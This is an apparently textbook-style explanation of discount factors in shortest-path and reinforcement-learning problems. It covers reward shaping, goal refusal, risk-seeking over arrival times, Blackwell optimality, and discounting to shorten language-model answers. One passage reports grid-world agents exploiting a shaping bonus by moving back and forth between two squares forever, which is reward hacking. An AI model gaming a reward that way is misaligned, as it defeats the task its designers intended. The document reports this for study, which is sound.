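| B to C | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C to G | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A to G | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B to G | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C to A | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

The discounted cost of the best route is now −0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.48. This is the route's original discounted cost, 4.52, minus the estimate of 5 at A. If h were the discounted cost-to-go, this difference would be 0, and every step of the best discounted route would cost 0.

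The shaping terms around a cycle no longer cancel within a single lap either. On the lap from A through B and C back to A, their discounted sum is −(1 − 0.9³) × 5 ≈ −1.36, so the lap appears to earn a bonus. But the lap also delays the agent's remaining −5 by three steps, which multiplies it by 0.729, so the overall sum is still −5.

Adding a constant k to h does not affect the search in A*. Under a discount, it changes the cost of each non-terminal step by −(1−γ)k. In a task that never ends, this lowers all values by k and leaves every preference unchanged, as *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves in terms of rewards. In a task with a goal, h must stay 0 at the goal, so the cost of the last step changes by the full −k. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a constant shift to offset a learner's starting values, but warns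 that the change at the last step can draw exploration towards any terminal state, good or bad, or drive it away from all of them.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested these effects on small grid worlds with γ = 0.99, using agents that could see only nearby squares. In one world, a strip of lava with a single gap separated the agent from the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. Shaping with the shortest-path distance sped up learning there, while the straight-line distance gave no clear benefit.

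The lava is a terminal state, so h must be 0 there too. Halfway to the goal, straight-line shaping gave a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses even out over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent new to the task learns from the single-step bonus first. Early in training, agents with straight-line shaping died in the lava more than twice as often.

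Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus for every move toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away. An agent could collect the bonus forever by going back and forth between two squares, and none of the 20 runs learned the task.

Some agents with shortest-path shaping got stuck in loops when they had a narrower view and the grid had a wall instead of lava. The leftover was an obvious possible cause, because it gives an agent a small reward at every step, even for standing still. Its undiscounted sum could reach 3.24 in an episode that ran out of time after 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then shifted h by a constant so that standing still incurred a shaping penalty. Some agents still got stuck, so the leftover alone can't explain the loops.

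## When does discounting change which route is chosen?

The discounted Bellman equation always has a single solution, but the policy that is optimal under it may not have the lowest total cost. Discounting reverses some choices between routes and leaves others the same at every discount factor. In some tasks it even makes the agent stay away from a goal it could easily reach. The effect depends on when the costs fall along each route and whether the arrival time is known in advance.

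### Equal costs and certain moves

If every step costs 1 and every move has a certain outcome, discounting never changes the best route. A route of T steps has a discounted cost of

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Each extra step adds a positive amount, so the cost rises with T for every γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a route of 10 steps costs 6.51 and a route of 20 steps costs 8.78. Never arriving costs 10, which is more than any route to the goal costs, so the agent goes to the goal whenever it can.

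The formula also links the two representations that Koenig compared for learners, a cost of 1 per action and a single reward of 1 at the goal. The discounted reward for arriving on move T is γ^(T−1), and so

discounted step cost = (1 − γ × discounted goal reward)/(1 − γ)

The cost falls whenever the reward rises, so the two representations rank all routes in the same order. Because the relation is linear, it also holds for averages, so the rankings are still the same when moves have random outcomes.

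A goal reward and a per-step cost rank routes differently only when γ = 1, because the goal reward is then the same for a late arrival as for an early one. A designer who wants short routes from a goal reward alone therefore has to discount it.

Language models trained on mathematics problems are in this position. The model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, so without a discount nothing discourages long answers. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward by γ for every token of reasoning. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful answers take L steps on average, its expected reward for γ close to 1 is approximately

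p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

Among equally accurate policies, the discount thus works like a small penalty of 1−γ per step. With discounting, the average answer of the model Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH set, the average fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values of γ and reported the one that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. In a separate test, smaller discount factors shortened answers further but could lower accuracy.

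### Costs that come late

When steps have different costs, a discounted agent may choose a route with a higher total because its largest cost comes late. Here are two routes of three steps each:

| Step costs | Total | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | 8 | 7.71 | 7.44 |
| 1, 1, 8 | 10 | 8.38 | 6.92 |

The route that ends with 8 costs 5 less on the first step than the route that starts with 6, and 7 more on the third. The agent takes the route that ends with 8 if 7γ² < 5, that is, when γ is below about 0.845. This is like borrowing 5 and repaying 7 two steps later, at an interest rate of 18% per step. An agent with discount factor γ accepts any loan with a rate below 1/γ − 1, which is 11% per step for γ = 0.9 and 25% for γ = 0.8.

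Late rewards lose weight in the same way. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robot chooses between repeating a printer loop and a mail loop. The mail loop is better in the long run, but the robot picks the printer loop if γ is below about 0.803. We get exactly this threshold if the printer loop takes 5 steps, the mail loop takes 10, and the mail loop gives four times the reward at its end.

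The number of steps also matters, even when the total cost is the same. A single road that costs 10 has a discounted cost of 10. A detour of ten roads that cost 1.5 each has a total cost of 15, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted cost is 9.77, so the agent takes the detour. Similarly, the driver who preferred the secondary road under a discount did so partly because of how many moves the map used to represent each road.

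This problem arises when a designer chooses how often a robot makes decisions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the discount factor is part of the objective, not the physical sample interval. If a robot decides ten times a second with γ = 0.99, its effective horizon is 100 steps, or 10 seconds. Raising the rate to a hundred decisions a second with the same γ shortens the horizon to 1 second. To keep the robot's preferences the same, the designer has to raise γ to about 0.999.

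### Refusing the goal

An agent that can delay a loss may delay it forever. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive the rule that an agent facing a single growing loss should put it off while it grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it. If the growth speeds up, there is a best moment to take the loss. If the growth rate always stays below the discount rate, the agent never takes the loss, which they compare to runaway debt. For example, if a debt of 1 grows by 5% per step, paying it after n steps has a discounted cost of (1.05γ)ⁿ. With γ = 0.9 this is 0.945ⁿ, which keeps falling, so the agent never pays. If γ is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952, the agent pays at once.

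Georgiev and colleagues show that an agent may never go to its goal even when every step of waiting has a cost. In their Proposition 3, moves are deterministic and every action has a positive cost, except for stopping at the goal. The agent has a route to the goal, but it can also enter a cycle that never gets there. For some choice of step costs and discount factor, the best discounted policy never reaches the goal, so its total undiscounted cost is infinite.

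The proof compares two finite numbers. If one lap of the cycle takes N steps and has a discounted cost of C, going round forever costs

C + γ^N C + γ^(2N) C + … = C/(1 − γ^N)

If we choose the costs and γ so that an endless loop has a lower discounted cost than every route to the goal, the agent circles forever.

Their example is a line of states from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent can move one state up or down, and a move from state x costs x + 1. Moving down from state 0 leaves the agent where it is, at a cost of 1. The trip from 0 to the goal has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. With γ = 0.9, the discounted costs are:

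| State | Total cost of going to the goal | Discounted cost of going to the goal | Discounted cost of staying at, or returning to, 0 forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 11.43 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 11.59 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.65 | 12.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.50 | 15.61 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 19.05 |

At state 0 the agent stays put, at state 1 it moves back to 0, and from state 2 onwards it goes to the goal. With γ = 0.95, the discounted cost is 20 for staying at 0 and 13.11 for going to the goal, so the agent goes to the goal from 0 as well. The switch happens at a discount factor of about 0.916.

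The best discounted cost-to-go rises from 10 at state 0 to 11 at state 1, then falls towards 0 at the goal, so state 0 is a local minimum. Georgiev and colleagues compare this to a known problem with potential functions in motion planning, where a robot that always moves downhill on an artificial landscape can get stuck in a local minimum.

The agent at state 0 isn't planning to leave later, either. Waiting for k steps and then going costs

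(1 − γᵏ) × 10 + γᵏ × 11.43

This is a weighted average of 10 and 11.43, so it is always above 10. After 15 steps the agent has incurred as much cost as the whole trip would have, but it faces the same comparison as at the start, so it stays where it is.

Proposition 3 says only that some combination of costs and discount factor produces a refusal. Equal step costs never do, as we saw. But we can find costs that do so for every γ below 1. Suppose that all moves cost 1, except for the last move into the goal, which costs H, and that the agent can also keep moving forever without arriving. If the agent is k moves away from the entrance, going to the goal costs

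(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏH

and staying away costs 1/(1−γ). Going is better only if H is below 1/(1−γ), however large or small k is. The agent is therefore willing to pay an entry cost up to its effective horizon.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that discounting may be acceptable in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but that in robotics it is a large and dangerous departure from the true cost. Many control engineers also prefer total cost because, according to *Convex Q-Learning, Part 1* (2020), its solutions come with stability guarantees under mild assumptions. A stable controller brings a system to its target and keeps it there, whereas the discounted agent at state 0 never leaves that state.

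### Gambling on the arrival time

Equal step costs rule out a refusal, but discounting can still change which route is chosen when the arrival time is random. Suppose one route always takes 6 steps. Another goes through a door that is open half the time, and takes 1 step if the door is open and 13 if it is closed. The door route takes 7 steps on average, so an agent that minimises expected total cost takes the 6-step route.

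A discounted agent minimises the average of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and so maximises E[γ^T]. With γ = 0.9, E[γ^T] is 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for the certain route and ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9¹³ = 0.577 for the door, so the agent tries the door. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.941 and 0.934, so it takes the certain route. The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.945.

The agent gambles because γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Compared with a certain arrival after 7 steps, arriving 6 steps early raises γ^T by 0.42 when γ = 0.9, while arriving 6 steps late lowers it by only 0.22. Jensen's inequality gives the general result for convex curves like this one:

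E[γ^T] ≥ γ^E[T]

If one route takes a fixed number of steps and another takes a varying number with the same average, a discounted agent prefers the varying one, whatever its discount factor. Economists call such an agent risk-seeking.

For γ close to 1, we can estimate how much the uncertainty is worth. The agent values a random arrival time about as much as a certain arrival after

E[T] − ½ ln(1/γ) Var(T)

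steps. The door's arrival time has a variance of 36. With γ = 0.945, the formula subtracts about 1 from the average of 7, which makes the door as good as the certain 6 steps. With γ = 0.99, it subtracts only 0.18.

Koenig gives a similar example with a delivery robot. One path always takes 344 seconds. The other leads through a door that is open half the time, and takes 120 seconds if the door is open and 576 if it is closed, or 348 on average. If the value of the delivery halves every five minutes, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9977 per second, the first path has a value of 0.45 and the door path averages 0.51. The door path is worth as much as a trip that always takes 291 seconds, even though it takes 4 seconds longer on average than the first path.

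In utility theory, a person who ranks plans by the average of γ^T has an exponential utility function. Koenig proves that discounting a goal reward is the same as maximising this utility in a task where every action costs 1. The discount factor then sets how strongly the agent seeks risk. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) had already adapted value iteration and policy iteration to agents with a constant attitude to risk, meaning one that doesn't depend on the time already spent. After 20 steps, for example, every option's value is multiplied by γ²⁰, so their order stays the same. The agent can therefore choose by looking only at its current state, which it couldn't do with most other nonlinear utility functions.

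The same idea suggests a fix for the routes with late costs. When actions have different costs, Koenig's equivalence gives a move of cost c the discount factor γᶜ, so the discounted goal reward is γ raised to the total cost of the route. The two three-step routes then earn γ⁸ and γ¹⁰, and the agent takes the one with a total cost of 8 for every γ. On the line of states, going from 0 to the goal earns γ¹⁵ and staying at 0 forever earns nothing, so the agent always sets out. Discounting by cost always selects the lowest total cost if moves are certain, but the agent still seeks risk if they are random.

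The amount of discounting needed to change the plan depends on the task. In another of Koenig's examples, a robot has to build a stack of three blocks in the order black, white, black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works, while stacking one block on another takes one minute and works one time in ten. The safe plan, painting two blocks, takes six minutes and remains the best for any discount factor above about 0.39 per minute. Below about 0.01, the best plan is one that takes 21 minutes on average but could take only three.

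People generally don't share this preference for uncertain dates. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Time Lotteries*, asked 197 people to choose between payments of the same size at different times. The first question offered $15 in two weeks, or $15 with a 75% chance of arriving in one week and a 25% chance of arriving in five. Both take two weeks on average, so anyone who maximises expected discounted utility should choose the random date. But 56% chose the certain date in a version of the experiment with short delays, and 66% in a version with longer ones. Across five such questions, at most one person in ten chose the more random date every time.

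Most of these people discounted the future in the usual way when both dates were certain, so their dislike of random dates needs a separate explanation. DeJarnette and colleagues propose a model that applies a further function to the discounted value before averaging. If that function is the logarithm, the average becomes E[T] × ln γ plus a constant, and the agent ranks routes by their average arrival time, as an agent with γ = 1 and equal step costs would. A function more concave than the logarithm makes the agent avoid uncertain dates.

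This has a drawback when prizes differ in size. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), the published version of the work, proves that in a very broad class of models, preferring a certain date to an uncertain one even once conflicts with stochastic impatience. Someone who is stochastically impatient would rather have an even chance of $20 today or $10 next year than an even chance of $10 today or $20 next year. The conflict matters less for an agent with one goal of fixed value, because the agent never has to match larger prizes with earlier dates.

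Designers can also set an agent's attitudes to time and risk separately. In a grid world in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), the agent commits to one of several targets. Each target takes a known number of moves to reach, but its reward may be uncertain. The best plan is different for each of the six combinations of three attitudes to risk and two ways of discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per step weakens with delay, the risk-neutral agent chooses an earlier target than it does under exponential discounting, while both risk-averse agents choose a later one.

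### When delay has a real price

Gambling on the arrival time is sometimes right. Koenig describes a programmer who sends an office robot to fetch a printout of a faulty program. If she finds the fault before the robot returns, she no longer needs the printout. When she has the same chance of finding it in every time step, γ^T is the probability that the printout is still useful on arrival. If that chance is one in ten, the robot arrives in time with a probability of 58% when it tries the door in the earlier example and 53% when it takes the certain route. The door is therefore the better choice, although it takes longer on average.

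In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish tasks like this from those where the discount is artificial. A discount is part of the task if rewards lose value with time, as money does when it could earn interest, or if something outside the agent's control may end the task. Tannira and Bettencourt add cases where the standard of comparison changes, as with inflation. In all these cases, the designer can work out γ from facts about the task.

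Such a calculation seldom gives the discount factors that designers use for robots. If a robot makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99, a random ending would justify that discount only if the robot ran for an average of 10 seconds before being stopped. An interest rate of 5% a year would justify a discount of less than two billionths per second. Koenig also points out that robots usually can't invest their resources to earn interest. Even in people and animals, according to Tannira and Bettencourt, the risk of death explains discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth as large as those that researchers measure.

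A constant γ also assumes that the risk is the same everywhere and at all times. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the agent's state or actions, as it would for a rover that breaks down mostly on rough ground. The discount factor should then vary with the move. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that exponential discounting fits a known, constant risk, while uncertainty about the size of the risk can lead to hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the chance of ending is either 1% or 20% per step, with equal probability. The discount factor for the first step is then 0.895. But a task that has lasted 20 steps probably has the lower risk, so the discount factor for the next step is 0.987.

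A real risk of ending could even justify the agent's refusal to leave state 0. If each step ends the task with probability 0.1, at no further cost, staying has an expected total cost of 10 and going has one of 11.43. The agent is correctly minimising its expected total cost, but under this measure a breakdown is no worse than reaching the goal, since both end the costs. If ending anywhere except at the goal instead costs D, an agent that stays at 0 is certain to incur D eventually, while one that sets out incurs it with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. Going is then better once D exceeds about 2.2, less than half the cost of the final move into the goal.

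## How close to one must the discount factor be?

On the line of six states, the agent at state 0 stays there when γ is below 0.916 and goes to the goal when γ is above it. This threshold came from comparing two plans. A designer usually wants a guarantee that doesn't require comparing every plan, and a simple one exists when moves are deterministic and costs are positive.

### A bound that secures arrival

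Let c_min be the smallest cost of any step before the goal. A route that never arrives has a discounted cost of at least c_min/(1−γ). The cheapest route to the goal has a total cost of J(s), and discounting can only lower that. The agent therefore arrives whenever c_min/(1−γ) exceeds J(s), which means

γ > 1 − c_min/J(s)

At state 0 of the line, c_min is 1 and J is 15, so the bound is 1 − 1/15 = 0.933, slightly above the exact threshold of 0.916. The bound can be much higher than necessary. If every step costs 1, the agent goes to the goal at any γ above 0, but the bound for a 100-step trip is 0.99.

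A discount factor above the bound guarantees that the agent reaches the goal, but not that it takes the route with the lowest total cost. In the earlier choice between one road that costs 10 and a detour of ten roads that cost 1.5 each, the bound is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. An agent with γ = 0.9 reaches the goal, but it takes the detour, for a total cost of 15. It switches to the single road only when γ reaches about 0.906.

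If all costs are positive whole numbers, a similar argument secures the cheapest route. Suppose the agent takes a route whose total is at least J + 1. Every step costs at least 1, so the first unit of cost falls on the first step, the second unit on the second step at the latest, and so on. The discounted cost is then at least 1 + γ + … + γ^J. This sum exceeds J, and so exceeds the discounted cost of the cheapest route, whenever

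γ > 1 − 2/(J(J+1))

For J = 5 this gives 0.933. This threshold can't be lowered much, because an agent choosing between one road costing 5 and six roads costing 1 each, for a total of 6, takes the six roads whenever γ is below 0.927. If J is unknown, any upper bound on it can be used instead, such as the largest road cost times the number of states.

### Rare failures

Random moves can push the threshold much higher. Suppose a safe road to the goal costs 10. A shortcut costs 1, but one time in a thousand it ends in a ditch. Waiting in the ditch costs 1 per step, and a tow to the goal costs 20,000. The shortcut's expected total cost is 1 + 20,000/1,000 = 21, so the safe road is better.

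For an agent with γ = 0.999, waiting in the ditch forever has a discounted cost of only 1,000, so it would never call the tow. The shortcut's discounted cost is then about 2, and the agent takes it. An agent chooses the safe road only when γ exceeds about 0.99989. If the failure were a thousand times rarer and the tow cost a thousand times more, the threshold would be about a thousand times closer to 1.

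Putting the start state's J of 10 into the arrival bound gives 0.9, which is clearly wrong here. With random moves, the bound holds if J is the largest expected cost-to-go of any state. That is 20,000 in this case, so the corrected bound is 0.99995. An agent that might never arrive must have some chance of entering a group of states that it never leaves. From there its discounted cost would be at least c_min/(1−γ), which is more than the cost of going to the goal when γ is above the bound.

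### Blackwell's theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal.

The proof starts from the values of a fixed policy. Its Bellman equation has no minimum, so it is a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. On the line, staying at state 0 has the value 1/(1−γ), and going to the goal has the value 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. They are equal when

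γ(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ − 5γ⁴) = 0

The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is 0.916. In general, the values of two policies at a state are equal either for every γ or for only finitely many γ, because a polynomial has finitely many roots. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there is a last crossing point below 1. Between that point and 1, the order of the policies doesn't change, so the best policy stays the same.

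Before that point, the order of the policies can change many times. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows how to build a problem in which two policies alternate as the optimal policy over any chosen series of intervals of γ. Raising γ a little therefore doesn't always bring the agent closer to the policy it would follow with γ near 1.

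### From Blackwell optimality to the lowest total cost

When every step before the goal has a positive cost and a proper policy exists, a Blackwell-optimal policy also minimises the expected total cost. For every γ close enough to 1, its discounted cost is no higher than any given proper policy's discounted cost, which is no higher than that proper policy's total cost. As γ rises to 1, the Blackwell-optimal policy's discounted cost rises to its own total cost, which is therefore finite and no higher than any proper policy's. The Blackwell-optimal policy must also reach the goal with probability one, because endless positive costs would add up to infinity.

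Free steps break this argument. In the earlier example where staying put costs nothing, no discount factor below 1 makes the agent leave.

Blackwell optimality also breaks ties in total cost. A route with step costs of 1 and then 3 has the same total as one with 3 and then 1, but a discounted agent always prefers the first because the larger cost comes later. Near γ = 1, the agent also still prefers uncertain arrival times, but only between routes with the same average length.

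### The Blackwell discount factor

A planner can know that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists without knowing which γ to use. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Earlier authors often used the value of γ from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, but this value can be too low.

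An example with rewards shows the difference. The agent chooses among three plans:

| Plan | Reward now | After one step | After two steps | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| 3 | 0 | 8/3 | −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 |

Plan 1 is optimal up to γ = 0.25, plan 2 between 0.25 and 0.5, and plan 1 again from 0.5 onwards. But plan 3 ties with plan 1 at exactly 0.75, so a planner that solved the problem with γ = 0.75 could return plan 3, which is worse than plan 1 at every other discount factor. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, not 0.5.

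Grand-Clément and Petrik bound this threshold without listing the policies. They subtract one policy's value from another's and put the result over a common denominator. The numerator is a polynomial that is zero wherever the two values cross. It is also zero at γ = 1, because both original denominators are zero there. If the costs and probabilities are fractions, the polynomial can be scaled to have whole-number coefficients. A 1979 theorem by Rump then gives a minimum distance between its different roots, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients, so no crossing can be closer to 1 than that distance.

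We can only bound how close γ must be to 1 if the costs have limited precision. An agent choosing between a cost of 1 now and a cost of 1 + ε one step later switches from the later cost to the earlier one as γ rises past 1/(1 + ε), and this threshold approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

The resulting bound is much stricter than necessary. For the original map of A, B, C and G, it requires γ to be within about 7 × 10⁻³⁶ of 1, but the true threshold is 0.376. Below that threshold, the agent at C prefers returning to A at a cost of 1 to reaching the goal at a cost of 2.

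### Tighter bounds

*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the bound by finding smaller limits on the coefficients and by replacing a theorem about the distance between any two roots with theorems about the distance between a root and 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the number of comparisons. A policy is optimal if changing its action at any single state brings no improvement, so the paper compares only policies that differ at one state. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials.

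The table applies the three general bounds to the original map and to the slippery map, where the move from B towards C fails one time in five. For each bound and map, γ must be within the listed distance of 1.

| | Certain moves | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bound | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| 2025 bound | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2026 bound | 0.0025 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True threshold | 0.62 | 0.63 |

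On the original map, the latest bound allows γ = 0.9975, which a planner can use. But the bounds approach 1 quickly as problems grow, and Gaubert and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is still too close to 1 to give a fast algorithm.

When moves are random, much of this growth is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a chain of states in which each attempt to step forward succeeds with probability 1/M, and otherwise the agent ends up at the start. Each attempt carries a penalty, and the last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With ten states, M = 10 and a penalty of 1 per attempt, the agent should keep trying only if γ is within about a billionth of 1, because the best policy depends on a very rare event, as in the ditch example.

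Better bounds are possible when moves are deterministic. Allamigeon and colleagues describe work from 2024 and 2025 in which, for costs of limited size, the logarithm of the required effective horizon grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. They also repair a related bound by Gaubert and colleagues, which relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition. Some problems with deterministic moves still need an effective horizon that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states. The whole-number bound derived above avoids this growth because it guarantees only the lowest total cost and does not settle ties.

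### Too close to one

A planner can't simply choose the largest γ that its computer can store, because the number of sweeps grows in proportion to the effective horizon, as shown earlier. Double-precision arithmetic also has only about 16 significant digits, so it would round the 2023 factor for the original map to exactly 1, and the guarantees that discounting provides would no longer hold.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that when γ is very close to 1, limited precision can hide the differences that distinguish a Blackwell-optimal policy from others with the same average or total reward. If one path has step costs of 1 then 3 and another has 3 then 1, their discounted costs differ by 2(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the difference is 0.02, but with γ = 0.9999999 it is 0.0000002, and a planner that stops at an accuracy of one millionth can't detect it. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a factor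 above the Blackwell threshold but below a practical limit that depends on the computation.

They also measured how the discount factor affected a learner in a small grid task that restarted after each arrival. The threshold, in the older sense of the term, was about 0.83. Q-learning with a factor near this value approached the best average reward faster than with higher factors, while lower factors led to worse policies. In other tests, the threshold changed with the number of states and the size of a reward, even within one family of tasks, so a factor tuned on one map may be wrong for another.

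The lost tie-breaks don't matter if total cost is the only concern, but they do if the designer uses discounting to break ties, as when training language models to give shorter answers.

### Accuracy first, then length

Ayoub and colleagues prove that this kind of tie-breaking works for tasks with a time limit and a single reward of 1 for success. Within any fixed set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest probability of success and, among policies that share this probability, the shortest successful answers on average. The proof uses the approximation given earlier, p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)], where p is the success probability and L is the average successful length. As γ approaches 1, any difference in p outweighs the length term. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L has the higher value.

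How close γ must be to 1 depends on how much the models being compared differ in accuracy. Suppose one model is right 91% of the time with answers of 218 tokens, and a second model, invented for this example, is right 90% of the time with answers of 170 tokens. The discounted reward is higher for the more accurate model only if γ^48 exceeds 0.90/0.91, so γ must be above about 0.9998.

Ayoub and colleagues also derive a bound from root separation, but they chose γ by experiment, as described earlier. Several other choices protected accuracy:

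- They discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and left a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted.
- They counted only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or the final zeros of long numbers.
- They penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, so that it wouldn't suddenly learn to stop reasoning.
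- Where shorter answers would have given the discounted model much less training data, they adjusted the number of answers generated to make the comparison fair.

The earlier results were for Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the results for the other models, with accuracy in per cent and average length in tokens. The two larger models were trained on a separate set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
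|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
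| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose slightly or stayed about the same in most rows, which fits the theorem, but it fell on OLYMPIAD for both models. The theorem describes the best policy in a set, but training may stop at a different one. A γ that preserves accuracy on the training problems may also be too low for harder ones.

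The theorem doesn't predict the large gains on AMC 2023 either, since a policy that was optimal without discounting would already have the highest possible accuracy. Training without a discount probably did not reach that optimum. Some of the gains may also be noise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there over five evaluation runs is from 21 to 29 correct answers out of 150.

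## What if the goal cannot always be reached?

A Mars rover can get stuck for good, and a robot can fall down a staircase. These are dead ends, states from which no policy can reach the goal. If every policy risks ending up in one, no policy is proper, and the 1991 theorem on stochastic shortest paths doesn't apply. Planning research still often assumes that at least one proper policy exists, as in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) and *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026).

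### Why total cost stops working

If every step costs 1, including steps in a dead end, the Bellman equation for the dead end is J = 1 + J, which no finite number satisfies. Any plan that might end there also has an infinite expected cost, however small the risk. If every plan carries some risk, a plan that fails one time in a million therefore has the same expected cost as one that fails nine times in ten.

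The problem is milder if the agent can avoid all dead ends from its starting state. Value iteration over the whole map still never converges, because the values of the dead ends keep rising. But *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows that a search from the starting state can find the best policy. As the search updates the dead ends, their values grow until the agent no longer chooses actions that could lead to them.

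Making dead ends free removes the infinite costs, but it can favor plans that fail. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with three possible first moves. Each may lead to a side state, where a second move costs 1 and reaches the goal or a dead end with equal probability.

| First move | Its cost | To goal | To side state | To dead end | Chance of arrival | Expected total cost |
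|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.9 |

An agent that minimises total cost chooses move 3, which nearly always fails. Discounting doesn't change this, because the discounted cost is −1 + 0.1γ for move 3 and 1 + 0.1γ for move 1, and the first is lower at every γ. If each step in the dead end costs 1 instead of 0, the agent chooses move 3 when γ is below about 0.69 and move 1 when it is above.

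### The hidden price of failure

Discounting keeps all values finite, but it also determines how much risk of failure is acceptable in exchange for arriving sooner. Suppose plan A always arrives in 20 steps, while plan B arrives in 2 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives. With a single reward of 1 on arrival, plan A is worth γ¹⁹ and plan B is worth 0.9γ. They are equal when γ¹⁸ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.994.

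| γ | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.810 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.826 | 0.891 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.899 | A |

A designer may choose γ = 0.99 only to make value iteration converge quickly. The agent will then accept failure in one run in ten to save 18 steps on the others. It would still choose plan B if that plan failed 16% of the time, because the plan's 0.84 chance of success would exceed 0.99¹⁸, which is about 0.83.

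The penalty that discounting assigns to failure is easier to see if we replace the reward with a cost of 1 per step, which ranks the plans in the same way. A run that never reaches the goal has a discounted cost of 1/(1−γ), so the penalty for failure equals the effective horizon. This penalty is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 171 steps at the value of γ where the agent switches plans. If losing the robot is as bad as 10,000 extra steps, both penalties are far too low.

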